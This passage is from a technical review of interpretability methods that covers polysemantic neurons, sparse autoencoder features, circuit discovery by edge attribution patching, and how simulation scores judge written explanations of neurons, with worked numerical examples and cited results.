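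The system found 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 compared with the same system without the rewriting step, so this result doesn't measure the benefit of splitting. The system can also lose meanings. For one Llama neuron, the first raw explanation concerned words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six final explanations mention calculation. This may be because HDBSCAN can leave out points that belong to no dense group.

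| Method | What it clusters | Number of groups | Would it find kind B in the example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Attribution Mapping | Attributions | Silhouette score | Only if A and B share some parts of the input |
| Neuron embeddings | Inputs times weights | Distance threshold | Rarely: it uses examples above 75% of the maximum |
| PURE | Contributions from the layer below | Fixed, usually at 2 | No: the top 100 are all A |
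| PRISM | Sentence embeddings | Fixed at 5 | Yes, if the unit fires on at most about 1% of texts |
| NeuronScope | Written conditions | Density of the conditions | No, if GPT-4o sees only the very strongest examples |

In the example, the unit's maximum is about 13, so Foote's cutoff would be about 9.8, which excludes every B input because the strongest scores about 9. PRISM does better with a unit that fires rarely. The top 1% includes all 1,000 firings if they come from 100,000 texts, but only the strongest 200, which are all A, if they come from 20,000.

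### Activation ranges

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* uses activation strength to separate a neuron's meanings. This would work well in the two-kind example, since guessing A for activations above 8 and B for those below 8 would be right 98% of the time.

The researchers ran language models on texts with known categories, such as world news, sports, business and technology. For each neuron, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its activations on each category's texts, and assigned that category the band from μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ. In the example, B's band runs from 3.5 to 8.5 and A's from 7.5 to 12.5.

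They then tried to make a model fail on one category without affecting the others. They selected the neurons with the largest average activations for that category, which made up half of the layer in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama-3.2-3B. They set these neurons to zero either on every text or only when an activation fell within the category's band. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last column gives the share of comparisons between two categories in which the activations overlapped by more than 75%.

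| Model and dataset | Target, whole neuron | Others, whole neuron | Target, band only | Others, band only | Overlap above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, DBpedia | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 | 9% |
| GPT-2, AG News | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 | 24% |
| GPT-2, Emotions | −73.5 | −10.3 | −73.7 | −4.4 | 26% |
| Llama, DBpedia | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 | 24% |
| Llama, AG News | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 | 28% |
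| Llama, Emotions | −79.5 | −69.6 | −79.7 | −59.4 | 42% |

In all six cases, zeroing only the band did almost as much damage to the target category as zeroing the whole neuron, and less to the others. It also preserved more of the model's general ability. For AG News, Llama's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 7.0 to 8.0 with bands and to 12.8 with whole neurons. Some of this advantage may come from zeroing fewer activations. Zeroing a band of the same size in an unrelated part of the range would show how much.

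The results for Llama are still poor, since an intervention against one category lowered scores on the others by 48 to 66 points. The overlap between categories varies widely, although the paper describes it as limited. In BERT on DBpedia, 86% of comparisons had an overlap below 25%, compared with only 4% in Llama on Emotions. If the two kinds in the example had means of 7 and 6 instead of 10 and 6, zeroing B's band would also remove 93% of A's activations. The paper acknowledges that ranges can't completely separate a neuron's concepts. Overlap may not be the only reason for Llama's losses, because the researchers had trained GPT-2 for these tasks but gave Llama only a few examples in the prompt.

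Bands also require labelled categories. A neuron's average activation can differ between sports and business because the texts differ in length, style or vocabulary, so a separate band doesn't prove that the neuron represents the category. The researchers examined texts from different parts of a band, and for one neuron, those in the middle were about technology and those near the top were also about business. But the language model that judged the texts was given the category names and each text's position in the band, so this is weak evidence.

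### Do SAE features solve the problem?

SAEs should reduce the problem, since researchers train them to give each meaning its own feature. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared SAE features with the original neurons of Gemma-2-2B. For each of four parts of speech, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. About 38% of the listed neurons were on all four lists, compared with about 18% of the listed features from an SAE with 16,000 features. An SAE with 65,000 features had even less overlap.

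Overlap of this kind can exaggerate polysemanticity. A feature that responds to legal language has one clear meaning, yet it fires on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Fereidouni and colleagues object to counting overlap for a different reason, which is that a unit may fire on several concepts at clearly different strengths. They therefore introduce a separability score for a unit and k concepts:

D = √(JSD / log₂ k)

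The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is the number of bits of information that the unit's activation gives about which concept an input belongs to, if all concepts are equally common. D is 0 if the activations have the same distribution for every concept, and 1 if the activation always identifies the concept. The average score over all units on AG News was 0.37 for the original neurons, 0.65 for the smaller SAE and 0.71 for the larger one. The gain on Emotions was smaller, from 0.32 for the original neurons to 0.43 for the smaller SAE and 0.45 for the larger one.

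A unit can score high without having a single meaning. The unit that fires at 10 on A and at 6 on B scores about 0.96, because its activation nearly always indicates the kind of input. The researchers also assign a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one concept. A feature that fires on only two texts can therefore raise the average if both happen to be in the same category.

The score does help predict how precisely a researcher can remove a concept. Fereidouni and colleagues multiply each activation by the probability that it belongs to some other concept. For B in the example, this leaves an activation of 10 unchanged, halves one of 8, and reduces one of 6 almost to zero. Across models and datasets, the score had a correlation of 0.77 with how selective these partial interventions were. In Gemma, this method was more selective on SAE features than on neurons in 38 of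 40 comparisons. When the researchers set whole units to zero, SAE features did better in only 19 of 40. Zeroing the features most active for one part of speech lowered accuracy on all parts of speech by the same amount, 68 points in one SAE. The features therefore don't correspond one to one with parts of speech.

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure directly whether the images that activate a unit resemble each other. If a_n is the unit's activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and s_nm is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images n and m, their monosemanticity score is

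MS = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m

summed over all pairs of different images. With many images, this is nearly the squared length of the activation-weighted average embedding, provided that each embedding has length 1. The score thus uses the warning that cosine similarity discards.

But it is still an average, so it can hide a small second meaning. Suppose two images have a similarity of 0.9 if they are of the same kind and 0.1 if they are not, and let p be the second kind's share of the total activation. Then

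MS = 0.9 − 1.6 · p(1 − p)

With p = 2%, roughly the proportion in Foote's neuron with a rare type, the score falls only from 0.90 to 0.87. A unit with a single, slightly broader meaning could also score 0.87. With p = 37.5%, as in the two-kind example, the score is 0.53, which a unit with one broad meaning could also have.

In a user study with 1,000 questions, people judged the higher-scoring set of images to be the more focused one 83% of the time. Agreement ranged from 57% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. Since participants compared sets of images, a meaning too rare to appear in a set couldn't affect their answers.

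In each CLIP layer that Pach and colleagues tested, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best feature in an SAE of the same width scored between 0.57 and 0.86. About 90% of the features in one such SAE scored higher than the original neurons. Part of this gap may come from differences in how often units fire. If a neuron's activations are normally distributed over 50,000 images, rescaling gives the typical image a weight of about 0.5, and the strongest 1% hold less than 2% of the total weight. The score is then close to the average similarity of all images, however similar the strongest ones are to each other.

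The results of Kopf and colleagues are less favourable to SAEs. The five descriptions of a feature were most similar to each other for Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, which suggests that each feature has one meaning. But the descriptions' average AUC was 0.43, below chance, and inaccurate descriptions can be similar even when a feature has several meanings. Ranking texts by average activation may have contributed to the low AUC, since a feature that fires on only one word in a long text has a low average.

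### When splitting goes too far

Wider SAEs score better on both separability and monosemanticity, but perhaps partly because they divide one concept among several features. Clustering can also divide a single concept, since k-means with k = 2 always returns two groups. If it divides activations that follow a single normal distribution, the two groups account for 64% of the variance, although there is only one kind of input. In the example with A and B, the two groups account for 81%. The silhouette score doesn't solve this, because it is defined only for two or more groups and so can't be used to test whether the examples should stay together.

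Several published methods seem to have split one concept into several groups. For a Llama neuron that earlier work described as responding to the names of certain US cities, NeuronScope gives three explanations: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and towns anywhere in the world. The third includes the first two. In a dataset of mushrooms, Global Attribution Mapping found three groups that shared, on average, eight of their ten most important features. For one neuron, PRISM formed five groups that all concern time. A human annotator labelled most of them "time measurements" and described the first by times of day and durations. To account for such cases, Kopf and colleagues report how similar the descriptions are, so a reader can see that the five groups describe one concept.

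Foote's clustering records the order in which groups merge, so a researcher can read a neuron's examples at several levels of detail. One neuron in GPT-2 small has six groups, two of which concern numbers of events and lie close together in the hierarchy. Foote reports that related but distinct groups are quite common in this model. Whether two such groups count as one meaning or two depends on the level at which the researcher cuts the hierarchy.

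A unit's examples can also look varied because they share a concept that people have no ready name for. Neuron 271 in ResNet-50 fires on toy windmills and dogs' ears, which CLIP places in separate groups. Dreyer and colleagues think the neuron responds to the triangular shapes in both. They point out that this is a problem for their own evaluation, because a method scores better for separating images that CLIP represents differently, even if the neuron responds to the same feature in them.

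If windmills and ears activate the neuron through the same neurons in the layer below, it becomes more plausible that the neuron responds to a shared property, such as a triangular outline. This isn't conclusive, because a lower neuron can itself be polysemantic and respond to windmills and ears for unrelated reasons. Later layers can also use a single property in different ways. The channel that Achtibat and colleagues found responding to watermarks, whiskers and the threads of spider webs may detect thin, light lines in all three, but the network uses them as evidence for different classes. One label could then describe what activates the channel, but describing its effects would take several.

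## Does a circuit pooled over many prompts describe one mechanism?

A circuit is a set of components and connections in a model that researchers consider responsible for a particular behaviour. To find one, they usually score every connection on many prompts and keep the connections with the highest average scores. The resulting circuit can combine several mechanisms, just as the average for a polysemantic unit combines several kinds of input.

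### Edge attribution patching

In a language model, an edge from component u to component v is the part of v's input that comes from u through the residual stream. Activation patching can measure an edge's effect exactly by replacing that part with u's output on a reference (or "corrupted") prompt. But this takes one run per edge, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small has on the order of 10,000 edges.

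Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP) in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. EAP estimates all these effects from gradients, as Kramár and colleagues do for single components. An example prompt from the indirect object identification (IOI) task is "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to".

1. Run the model on a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names, and store each component's output, z_u*.
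2. Run it on the original prompt, store the outputs z_u, and compute a metric M, such as the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom".
3. Use one backward pass to find how M changes with the input of each component.
4. Score each edge: g(u→v) = (z_u* − z_u) · ∂M/∂(input of v).
5. Repeat this for many pairs of prompts and average each edge's scores. Averaging absolute values instead prevents the cancellation between prompts that Kramár and colleagues measured.
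6. Rank the edges by the size of their averages and keep the top k.

Instead of fixing k, researchers often keep the smallest set of top edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%, according to Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. Faithfulness measures how well the circuit reproduces the behaviour when all other edges carry their corrupted values:

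(M of circuit − M of empty circuit) / (M of full model − M of empty circuit)

EAP's estimates can be poor. Syed and colleagues compared them with exact patching in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, and found an R² of only 0.27. Even so, on two of three tasks, EAP was better than an earlier automated method at matching the circuits that people had found by hand.

EAP can be wrong because it uses the gradient at a single point. That gradient can be zero even for an edge that matters, as with the function that flattens out above 1. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, which applies integrated gradients to edges. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the original and the corrupted run, then multiplies this average by the change in u's output.

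Both methods need a corrupted version of every prompt. *Beyond Patching* notes that such pairs are feasible to write for templates like IOI but much harder for natural text, which helps explain why most of the evidence on pooled circuits comes from short, artificial prompts.

### Two routes with the same average

Suppose a model can produce an answer through route A or route B. On half of the prompts, A has an effect of 1 and B has an effect of 0, and on the other half the effects are reversed. Each route's mean effect is 0.5, the same as if the model used both routes at half strength on every prompt.

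The covariance of the per-prompt effects distinguishes the two cases:

mean(A · B) − mean(A) · mean(B)

If the prompts alternate between the two routes, A · B is always 0, so the covariance is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If every prompt uses both routes at half strength, the covariance is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

| Rule | Prompts alternate between A and B | Every prompt uses both at half strength |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effect of at least 0.6 | Nothing | Nothing |
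| Mean effect of at least 0.4 | A and B | A and B |
| Union of single-prompt circuits, cutoff 0.6 | A and B | Nothing |
| Intersection of single-prompt circuits, cutoff 0.6 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Union of single-prompt circuits, cutoff 0.4 | A and B | A and B |
| Intersection of single-prompt circuits, cutoff 0.4 | Nothing | A and B |

With a cutoff of 0.6 on the means, a researcher would conclude that neither route matters, although on every prompt one of them accounts for the whole effect. With a cutoff of 0.4, the circuit contains both routes and is perfectly faithful on both kinds of prompt, so its faithfulness doesn't show that the prompts use different routes.

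A covariance of 0 does not prove that the prompts are alike. The covariance would also be 0 if each prompt had a 50% chance of using A and, independently, a 50% chance of using B. The variance of A's effect would then be 0.25, whereas it would be 0 if every prompt used both routes at half strength.

A model with 10,000 edges has about 50 million pairs of edges, so checking every covariance is rarely practical. Averaging can also hide rare routes. A route that accounts for the whole effect on 5% of prompts and none of it on the rest has a mean contribution of 0.05, so it ranks below an edge that contributes 0.1 on every prompt.

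### Circuits from mixed tasks

Rai and colleagues created a real version of the two-route example by mixing tasks, including addition and entity binding. In entity binding, a prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the contents of one box. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each containing the top 5% of edges, and tested them on new prompts.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
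|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for one task barely works on the other, so the model must process the tasks at least partly in different ways. But the circuit from the mixture does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of its edges, 15% appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither, so it is mostly a union of the two. Llama has about a million edges at this level of detail, so a circuit with 5% of them has room for more than one mechanism. A much smaller circuit might have to leave one out.

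Researchers would not knowingly pool tasks as different as addition and boxes, so they also tested variants of a single task, such as IOI with two or three people, or questions about the first or the eighth object in a list. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and checked whether it worked on the other variants. In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 pairs neither did.

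The seven pairs are the best evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. A one-way result is harder to interpret, because the circuit for a difficult variant may contain the circuit for an easy one. The researchers counted a circuit as failing whenever its shortfall exceeded the noise in their measurements, so some of the failures may be small, but others are large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own variant and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

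Edge overlap between two circuits is a poor guide to whether they are interchangeable. The median overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) was 0.54 for pairs in which each circuit could replace the other, 0.55 for pairs in which only one could, and 0.45 for pairs in which neither could.

### How circuits vary with the sample

Alternating routes can make a circuit unstable even if every score is exact. Suppose a researcher draws 20 prompts at random from the alternating case and keeps any route with a mean score of at least 0.6. About a quarter of such samples give a circuit with only A, a quarter give one with only B, and half give an empty circuit. With 10,000 prompts, the circuit is practically always empty. More data makes the averages more precise but does not reveal that they mix two kinds of prompt.

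Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this kind of instability in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They treat a circuit as an estimate of each edge's mean effect over all possible prompts, and measure how much that estimate varies between samples. When they computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small for individual prompts, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. For EAP scores, which approximate these effects, it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds a lot of noise to the real differences between prompts.

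If an edge's standard deviation across prompts equals its mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is precise enough to identify a strong edge, but edges near the cutoff can easily move in or out of the circuit.

The researchers tested how this affects whole circuits by drawing 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and running EAP-IG on each. They did this for three models and three tasks. The average overlap between two circuits was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The overlap was 0.790 with freshly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. The researchers tentatively suggest requiring an overlap of at least 0.8 under resampling before calling a circuit stable.

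Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than generating new prompts did, which is odd because both should cause about the same variation in a simple average if the datasets are equally large. The low figure for new prompts may therefore partly reflect details of the set-up. The figure for paraphrases also covers only two of the three tasks.

The choice of statistic had an even larger effect. On the Greater-Than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The siege lasted from 1741 to 17" with a later year. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, summing the EAP-IG scores across prompts gave a circuit with 16 edges, and taking their median gave one with 10. The reported overlaps imply that the two circuits share at most three edges. Yet each gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts, so this test gives no reason to prefer either.

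Some of the circuits in this comparison were too small and inaccurate to be strong evidence about the model. On IOI they had between 3 and 12 edges, and their answers differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts. Replacing one edge in a three-edge circuit halves the overlap.

### Averages of faithfulness

Researchers also average over prompts when they test a circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined an IOI circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand in GPT-2 Small. Those researchers had reported that it recovers 87% of the model's logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the incorrect one.

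To get this figure, they averaged the logit differences over all prompts before calculating the percentage. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher result. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. The averages are 2.25 and 1.5, so the circuit recovers 67%. But the individual percentages are 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Prompts on which the model's logit difference is close to zero can dominate an average of percentages. Miller and colleagues found individual percentages in the tens of thousands.

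The score also depends on how the researcher disables the rest of the model. Cutting individual edges gave much higher scores than removing whole components, and replacing activations with their average gave higher scores than replacing them with activations from another prompt. With one reasonable combination of these choices, the median score was well above 100%.

Scores varied widely between prompts with every method used, and the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Scores far above and far below 100% offset each other, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. In the two-route example, a circuit with only A would have an average faithfulness of 50% in both cases, but if the prompts alternate, it would score 100% on half of them and 0% on the rest.

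Part of the variation was systematic. Scores were higher when the correct name was introduced second than when it was introduced first. This suggests that GPT-2 may process the two orders differently, and a later study of single-prompt circuits supports that.

### Components that matter at particular positions

Most automatic methods also pool over the positions in a prompt, so each edge gets one score for the whole text and is in the circuit at every position or at none. Suppose one edge scores 9 at one position and −8 at another, a second scores 6 at a single position, and a third scores 1 at each of ten positions. Their sums are 1, 6 and 10, so the edge with the largest effect at any single position ranks last.

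Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how much cancellation between positions changes the ranking of edges for IOI in GPT-2 Small. They ranked all edges twice, once taking the absolute value of each edge's score at every position before summing over a prompt's positions, and once taking it only after summing. Of the edges in the top 1%, 17.1% differed between the rankings, compared with only 3.9% when they used the same rule on different subsets of the data. The cancellation happens within a single prompt, so adding more prompts doesn't help. Ranking edges by their largest score within a prompt, instead of their total, changed 17.5% of the top 1%.

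Their method scores every edge separately at each position and also covers attention between positions. An attention head compares a "query" from the current position with "keys" from earlier ones, which determines where it copies "values" from. The researchers replace one query, key or value with its corrupted version, recompute the head's output, and multiply the change in output by the gradient.

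Averaging such scores over prompts requires aligning the prompts first, because the fifth word of one may have nothing to do with the fifth word of another. The researchers do this with a schema that divides every prompt into labelled spans. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be the "subject", although they differ in length. To score an edge between two spans, the researchers sum the scores over all the spans' tokens in each prompt, then average the sums over prompts.

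Position-aware circuits matched the faithfulness of ordinary ones on the Greater-Than task with orders of magnitude fewer edges. An ordinary circuit must include an edge at all positions even if it matters at only one, so much of the reduction comes from removing edges at positions where they do nothing.

As with images, the result depends on the alignment. When a language model wrote the schema from the prompts alone, it put all four digits of the starting year in one span. A schema written by people separated the century from the last two digits, which the model under study has to compare. This schema gave more faithful small circuits. The language model made the same division once the researchers told it which tokens most affected the output. All prompts must also have their spans in the same order, so differently ordered sentences need separate circuits.

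### Weights between features

Some summaries describe how the units of a model influence each other in general, rather than on one task. An early example is Summit, a visualisation system for image classifiers that Fred Hohman and colleagues published in 2019. For each class, such as "white wolf", it counts how many images make each channel respond strongly, and how often each channel is among the main influences on a channel in the next layer. It then draws the most important channels and connections as a graph. The counts do not record which connections occur together. Two connections that each appear on half of the images could be parts of one mechanism that always appear together, or alternatives that never do.

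Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a more detailed version for language models in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features predict the outputs of the model's neuron layers instead of reconstructing a list of activations. Each feature reads one direction of the residual stream and writes to later layers. The direct weight from feature s to a later feature t is

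V = (sum of the directions s writes before t reads) · (direction t reads)

On any prompt, s contributes its activation times V to the input of t. V is the same on every prompt, so it seems to be an ideal general description that needs no averaging.

The problem is interference, a consequence of superposition. Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost every pair has a nonzero weight between them. A large weight can connect two features that never fire on the same text, and such a weight never has any effect. For a feature that makes the model name a game, many of the largest weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

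Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe such a weight in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. In their one-layer model, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions" as the next token. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse.

To correct for interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by a measure of how active the features are together. Writing a_s and a_t for the activations, they use two versions:

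expected residual attribution (ERA) = V · mean(a_s, counted as 0 where t is inactive)

target-weighted version (TWERA) = V · mean(a_s · a_t) / mean(a_t)

Suppose s has a weight of 5 to a feature that never fires with it, and a weight of 0.5 to a feature t that fires on 1% of tokens, always when s has an activation of 4. The weight of 5 becomes 0 under both ERA and TWERA. The weight of 0.5 becomes 0.01 · 4 · 0.5 = 0.02 under ERA and 4 · 0.5 = 2 under TWERA. When the researchers ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of them made sense.

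The corrected weight depends on the probe dataset as well as the model. If we added texts to the dataset on which t fires without s, so that only a tenth of t's activation coincided with s, the TWERA would fall from 2 to 0.2 even though the model was unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small weights had a high TWERA, so in those cases the ranking reflects joint activity at least as much as connection strength.

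Averaging over joint activity also hides inhibition. If s has a weight of −5 to a feature and always prevents it from firing, the two are never active together, so both corrected weights are 0. The more completely one feature suppresses another, the less of that suppression appears in the summary. Both formulas also omit influence through attention. In the one-layer model, the largest positive direct weights to a feature for line breaks came from positions in the text, but position's contribution through attention almost exactly offset them.

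Removing interference does not necessarily leave a readable circuit either. The one-layer model has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. Turner and colleagues deleted the 70% of these weights that affected the output least, and the loss rose by only about 0.01. But 48% of the weights in a random sample improved predictions on average, and keeping that share would leave far too many to inspect.

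### Single-prompt circuits and the case for pooling

The most direct way to avoid mixing mechanisms is to compare the circuits of single prompts before averaging them, as PURE does with the images that activate a neuron. Rai and colleagues take each prompt's EAP-IG scores and mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total. They compress the resulting list of marks to 20 numbers per prompt, group the prompts with k-means, and find a circuit for each group. In the alternating two-route case, the lists would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are easy to separate.

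When the prompts came from different tasks, clustering produced groups that each contained only one task. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed in both directions, 87% to 100% of prompts were in a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% expected by chance. In four of these pairs, the groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants, though random groups also showed some of this division in two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also had to specify the number of groups for single tasks, because the automatic criterion produced too many. Clustering can therefore suggest that a task involves several mechanisms, but it misses subtle differences.

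Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) find circuits without using corrupted prompts in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method starts from the components that directly support the answer. For each attention head involved, it finds which earlier components made the head attend where it did, and along which directions they wrote. It then repeats this for the heads among those components. The resulting IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small have 154 connections on average.

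These circuits form distinct clusters. In GPT-2 they depend strongly on the order of the names, which fits the difference in faithfulness that Miller and colleagues found. In Pythia-160M they depend on smaller changes in wording. Across languages, the model uses many of the same components but often sends different signals between them, so a pooled list of components could be identical for English and another language even though the signals differ.

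The main argument for pooling is that a single prompt provides weak evidence. When EAP scores vary by more than their mean, one prompt's ranking is largely noise, and clustering such rankings may group prompts by the errors in them. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces independent noise to a tenth of its size. Pooling may also be enough when a researcher only wants to know which parts of a model a task requires, because a union of several mechanisms correctly answers that question.

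A general claim also requires more than one example. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the sum, while another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. To check whether the model adds other numbers this way, they examined all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked at the weights between features active on at least ten of them. Most of these connections made sense, and the same kinds of feature were linked in the same way across different sums. Restricting the analysis to addition removed much of the interference without averaging over joint activity.

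Pooling circuits can miss structure that prompts share if the units are too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. An intersection of the twelve circuits would contain no feature for saying "during", while a union would contain many that each apply to only some of the prompts. To find shared structure, the researchers group features with related meanings by hand before comparing graphs, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

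## How can a summary of a unit be tested?

Researchers can test a summary by using it to predict how the unit behaves on inputs that weren't used to write it. If the predictions fail, the summary is probably wrong or incomplete. How strongly correct predictions support the summary depends on which inputs the researchers chose, how they scored the predictions, and whether they only observed the unit or also changed its output.

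### Simulation scoring

The best-known test comes from OpenAI's project on GPT-2 XL, in which GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every neuron. It has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads some of the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a short explanation.
2. A "simulator", also GPT-4, receives the explanation and other excerpts without their activations. It predicts how strongly the neuron fires at each token.
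3. The researchers correlate the predicted activations s with the real activations a:

score = cov(s, a) / (sd(s) · sd(a))

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. More than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10.

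The score depends heavily on the test excerpts. Zhang and Wang describe a "random-only" test, which uses five random excerpts of 64 tokens, and a "top-and-random" test, which adds five of the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly. Random excerpts are a fair sample of ordinary text, but five of them contain only 320 tokens. If a unit fires on one token in 10,000, there is a 97% chance that it doesn't fire on any of those tokens, and the correlation is then undefined because the unit's activations are all zero. Adding strong excerpts guarantees some firings, but then half of the test is text that is extremely rare in practice.

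Much of a top-and-random score can come from telling strong excerpts apart from random ones. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reanalysed 400 of OpenAI's neurons, where GPT-4's predictions averaged 0.160. A rule that predicts 1 at every token of the five strongest excerpts and 0 everywhere else scored 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the neurons. Predicting each excerpt's true mean activation at all of its tokens would score 0.288. Neither rule indicates which words within an excerpt make the neuron fire.

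GPT-4 didn't know which excerpts were the strongest, so it could not have used these rules. But an explanation such as "texts about cooking" can score fairly well if the strong excerpts are about cooking and the random ones aren't, even if the neuron fires on one particular word in recipes. The paper therefore recommends separately checking how well the predictions match the activations within excerpts.

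A high score doesn't show that the network uses a unit either. OpenAI's researchers started from random directions in layer 10 and repeatedly adjusted them to fit the simulator's predictions better. According to Atkinson and Feucht, their average top-and-random score reached 0.718, higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons. The procedure doesn't check whether later layers respond to these directions.

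### Overly broad explanations

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a unit from OpenAI's project that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that covers every "stop" still scored highly. This explanation has high recall because it covers the unit's firings, but poor precision because most uses of "stop" don't activate the unit.

If firings are rare and equally strong, and the predictions are all-or-nothing, the correlation over a large sample of ordinary text is approximately

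√(precision × recall)

Suppose a unit responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "can't", and one "stop" in ten follows either word. The explanation "the word 'stop'" then has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.32. In a top-and-random test, the five strong excerpts all contain "don't stop" or "can't stop". If one token in 5,000 is "stop", the five random excerpts contain no "stop" in 94% of cases. In those cases, the correlation is 1 as long as the strong excerpts contain no other "stop". The same explanation can therefore score 0.32 or 1, depending on the text used to test it. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) notes that top-and-random scoring penalises predictions that are too low more than predictions that are too high, and so tends to favour broad explanations.

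An explanation can also be too narrow. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature described as firing on "stop" only after "don't", although it also fires after "won't". This explanation has high precision but low recall.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* warns that overly broad explanations become a more serious problem as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. Measuring precision with a GPT-4 simulator is extremely expensive, so the researchers used explanations that a program can check. Their method, an improved version of Neuron to Graph, takes a text that activates a feature and finds the shortest ending that still activates it at least half as strongly as the full text did. It then tests which of the remaining tokens can be replaced with filler. This produces token patterns that a program can search for in any amount of text. The patterns for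 one feature had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and those for another had 0.06 and 0.05. The second feature may still be meaningful, because token patterns can't express an idea like "sarcasm".

Researchers can also measure the precision of an ordinary written explanation with little effort by starting from inputs that fit it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) did this for 300 of OpenAI's explanations that had scored at least 0.8. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. To measure recall, the researchers searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the explanation.

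Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, even though these were among the best-scoring explanations. A neuron that GPT-4 had described as responding to days of the week failed to fire on "Thursday" in one sentence, but fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The simulation scores had a correlation of only −0.1 with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. But all of these scores were between 0.8 and 1, so a score of 0.8 could still be better than one of 0.1. The precision figure gives rare and common words equal weight, so it could be different for ordinary text.

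### Metrics that miss large errors

Even with well-chosen inputs, some metrics barely change when an explanation becomes much worse. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that almost all published tests compare the same two lists: the unit's activation on each input, and whether each input fits the explanation. They propose two sanity tests for the metric that compares the lists. The missing labels test removes the label from a random half of the inputs marked as fitting a correct explanation, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra labels test marks extra inputs as fitting, which imitates one that is too broad. A reliable metric should give a clearly lower score in both tests.

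Suppose a unit outputs 1 on 100 of 10,000 inputs and 0 on the rest. A perfect explanation would score 1 on every metric in the table.

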